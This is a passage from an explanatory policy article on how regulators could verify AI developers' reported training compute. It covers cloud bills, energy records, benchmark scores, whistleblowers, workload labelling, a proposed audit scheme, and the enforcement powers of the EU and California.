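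Bills give an upper limit on a customer's compute rather than an estimate of one run. If a customer rented 16,384 H100s (the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B) for 90 days, the chips could have done 1.3 × 10^26 operations at their 16-bit peak, or 5.0 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation. The regulator would still not know how much of that went into one model, since the customer could also have used the chips for tests or to serve its users.

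The records are more useful for clearing a small developer. Even with 8-bit arithmetic at peak speed, an H100 would need 1.4 million hours to do 10^25 operations. A company that had rented only a million hours, and had no other chips, could use its bills to show that its own computation was below the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary system in which developers ask their cloud companies for such records as proof of compliance. The records wouldn't cover compute that went into a purchased dataset or another company's base model.

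Bills also show how much a developer spent, which is easier to audit than the number of operations. Casper and colleagues argue that separate thresholds for cost and compute could protect against error or fraud in either figure. At 40% utilisation and an assumed $2 per H100-hour, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million. A developer that reported far less compute than that but had paid far more would have to explain what the rest of the money bought.

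A cloud company can see only the chips it rents out, so its records would miss part of a run that a developer spread across several providers. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist conclude that cloud companies could probably detect attempts to divide or alter work to avoid regulation. But if several companies each held part of the evidence, someone would still have to combine their records.

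The legal obstacles may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. Erben and colleagues say about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need cooperation from other governments or a way to enforce its rules abroad. Cloud companies may also refuse to share information they have promised customers they will keep confidential.

### Companies that own their data centres

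If a developer owns its chips, there may be no outside cloud company to ask about its compute use. Google both develops models and rents out chips, so its cloud records wouldn't be independent evidence about its own models. Meta and xAI have also built their own large clusters.

A regulator could estimate how many chips a company has from sales records, public statements, satellite images or electricity use. The number of chips limits how much compute a training run could have used, but for a large company this limit is very loose. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, that many chips could do 1.2 × 10^27 operations, more than 30 times the number used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

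Knowing about the chips can still help a regulator find undeclared training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in 29 days. But the 16,384 chips Meta used for Llama had a combined peak of only 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is below the order's reporting limit, even though training the model used almost four times as many operations as the EU threshold.

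Erben and colleagues also discuss chips that log their own activity for regulators to inspect. This approach could cover both rented and privately owned chips, but it would need new technology and cooperation from chipmakers and many governments.

### Energy records

Developers, data-centre operators and electricity suppliers all have energy records. The EU AI Act requires the technical documentation for a general-purpose model to include its known or estimated energy consumption. Erben and colleagues suggest calculating chip-hours from energy consumption and comparing the result with the developer's own estimates.

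Suppose a developer reports that training on H100s took 10 gigawatt-hours. If each chip and its share of the servers and cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, the run took 7.1 million chip-hours, or about 1.0 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. Different but still reasonable assumptions give a wide range:

| Power per chip | Utilisation | Estimated total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 kilowatts | 30% | 6.7 × 10^24 |
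| 1.4 kilowatts | 40% | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 1.2 kilowatts | 50% | 1.5 × 10^25 |

All three rows use the 16-bit peak, and 8-bit arithmetic would widen the range. The two-chip experiment could produce a better estimate because its power readings came from the chips and the researcher had fitted the formula to known runs. An electricity supplier normally measures only the whole site, where the operator may be training several models and serving customers at the same time.

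These records are therefore most useful for finding large discrepancies. If a site used 50 gigawatt-hours and its owner could account for only 10, the regulator would have good reason to ask about the other 40.

### Results that look too good

Anyone who can use a model can test it and compare its scores with those of models whose training compute is public. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that score unusually well for their reported compute. This evidence doesn't depend on the developer's records, and a regulator could use it to spot-check models reported well below the threshold.

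But test results depend on how well a developer used its compute as well as how much it used. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics and programming with less than a tenth of the operations. A check based on those scores might have suggested that DeepSeek was hiding more than 90% of its compute, although its chip-hours are consistent with the lower figure.

A test score can set a minimum for training compute only if the regulator knows the most efficient training method available. Developers keep their best methods private, and distillation or reinforcement learning can raise some scores with very little compute. An unexpectedly high score is therefore a reason to ask questions, but only weak evidence of a false report. The check can also miss a developer that underreports the compute used for an inefficient model, because the model's scores may look normal for the reported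 figure.

### Employees who know about missing work

Employees of the developer, its cloud company or a data supplier can reveal things that chip records and test scores can't, such as a second training run or an instruction to leave something out of the report. They might not know the exact total, but they could tell a regulator which records to request.

Erben and colleagues point out that the EU's whistleblower directive applies to violations of the AI Act. They recommend protected reporting channels and leave open whether developers' employees need additional protection.

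This evidence is unpredictable because it depends on someone noticing a problem and taking the risk of reporting it. Large training runs are hard to hide because they involve many people, but mislabelling a few batches of synthetic data might involve only a small team, whose members may honestly believe they applied the rules correctly.

### Why chip records need labels

An auditor could know exactly how many operations a company's chips performed and still not know a model's official total. The European rules count forward passes that generate training text, but not those that test the finished model or answer customers, and the chips perform much the same operations in all three cases.

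The invented project used earlier to compare five sets of rules performed 1.47 × 10^25 operations, of which 1.05 × 10^25 counted under the EU guidelines. If its developer labeled 6 × 10^23 operations of useful text generation as a failed experiment, the official total would fall to 9.9 × 10^24. Relabeling 4% of the project's operations would therefore take the model below the threshold without changing the chip records.

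Each exclusion in the guidelines requires a different kind of information:

| Work a developer may leave out | Similar work that should count | What an auditor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | Scoring answers for reinforcement learning | Whether the results affected later training |
| A failed synthetic-data experiment | Discarded samples from a successful one | Which batches helped produce the final dataset |
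| Generating public training text | Generating private training text | What the developer published, and when |
| Training a teacher model | Training the student | Which model's parameters the job changed |
| An exploratory training run | A run whose model the developer merged into the final one | What happened to the resulting parameters |
| Recomputing a forward pass | The original forward pass | How the training software saved memory |

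Some of these facts don't exist yet when the job runs. A developer may generate text as an experiment in March and decide to train on it in June. A label that was accurate in March would then be wrong, so the records need to track how the data and parameters are used after the job ends. Recomputation poses a different problem. It happens inside the main training job, so a label for the whole job can't separate it from the rest of the job's compute.

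Several jobs can also share a chip, and according to Erben and colleagues, monitoring software can't measure each job's utilisation separately. A developer could reserve different chips for work that counts and work that doesn't, but this might slow training. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques. That advice is hard to reconcile with their own proposal, which relies mainly on hardware measurements but leaves out synthetic data generation and discarded branches.

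### A proposal to audit every workload

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed recent plan for such labels. Dean and Larsen want AI companies to limit how much compute they use to make AI more capable, and an auditor couldn't check that limit without knowing what the chips were doing.

Their plan has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who started the job. Depending on the type of work, it also gives the model, the code and data, and whether the output feeds into training.
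2. People and AI systems sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and other research. The company also estimates how much compute was idle.
3. The company publishes the share in each category, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimate of the error.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. It would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked.

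The random sample could be quite effective at catching large errors. If 10% of the compute in that category really belonged to capability research, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If the share were only 1%, the chance would be 26%, rising to 70% over four disclosures. These figures assume that the auditor would recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which may be difficult when a project serves several purposes.

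Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, if companies adopted them as well as the basic logs. They reached this figure by argument rather than by a trial, so it would be optimistic to treat it as more certain than the 10.4% from the two-chip experiment. In their blog version, they say that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

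An error of 6% of a company's total compute could also be a much larger share of the compute for one model. If the final training run used 10% of the company's compute, that error would equal 60% of the run. This matters for a company like OpenAI, where final runs seem to have taken about a tenth of spending on research compute in 2024.

The plan measures chip-hours, adjusted for different chips, and sorts them by purpose. To calculate a training-compute total, a company would also have to link every job to the models it helped make and convert the hours into operations. Recording whether outputs feed into training would help count the compute used for synthetic data and distillation. Links between jobs would help trace experiments started by AI agents. But a single category for capability research would be too broad for the EU's total, because it would include experiments that the guidelines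 leave out.

### What regulators can demand

Under EU law, the AI Office can already request much of this information from developers. The technical documentation they must provide on request covers energy use, the compute used, the training time and the design of the training process. The office can also ask for any other information it needs to assess compliance. A developer just below 10^25 FLOP therefore has to show the regulator its calculation if asked.

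The European Commission exempts some open-source models from the documentation duty unless they have systemic risk. If the developer of an exempt model reports a total just below the threshold, the AI Office can still ask for information, but the developer might not have kept the records needed to answer.

The Commission can also evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks, and recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

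These powers apply to the company that provides the model. Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Act lets the AI Office demand data from cloud companies. Evaluating a model also doesn't give inspectors access to the chips that trained it, so the AI Office mostly has to compare documents the developer supplied.

The AI Office has been requesting information since August 2026, but there is no public sign that it has demanded chip logs to check a compute total or fined a developer for reporting a false one.

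California has less direct authority. SB 53 doesn't seem to give any agency specific power to demand compute records, and it doesn't require developers to publish their totals. The state's Attorney General can sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation, and could seek records in such a case. California doesn't appear to have done this to check training compute.

The difference matters most for developers that say they are below the threshold. In the EU, most of them still have to document their compute. In California, a developer that says its models took less than 10^26 operations is outside the law's definition and doesn't have to file regular reports, so the state would first need a reason to doubt the figure. The independent monitors that California proposed in November could change this, but only if they had access to the chip logs and covered companies below the threshold.
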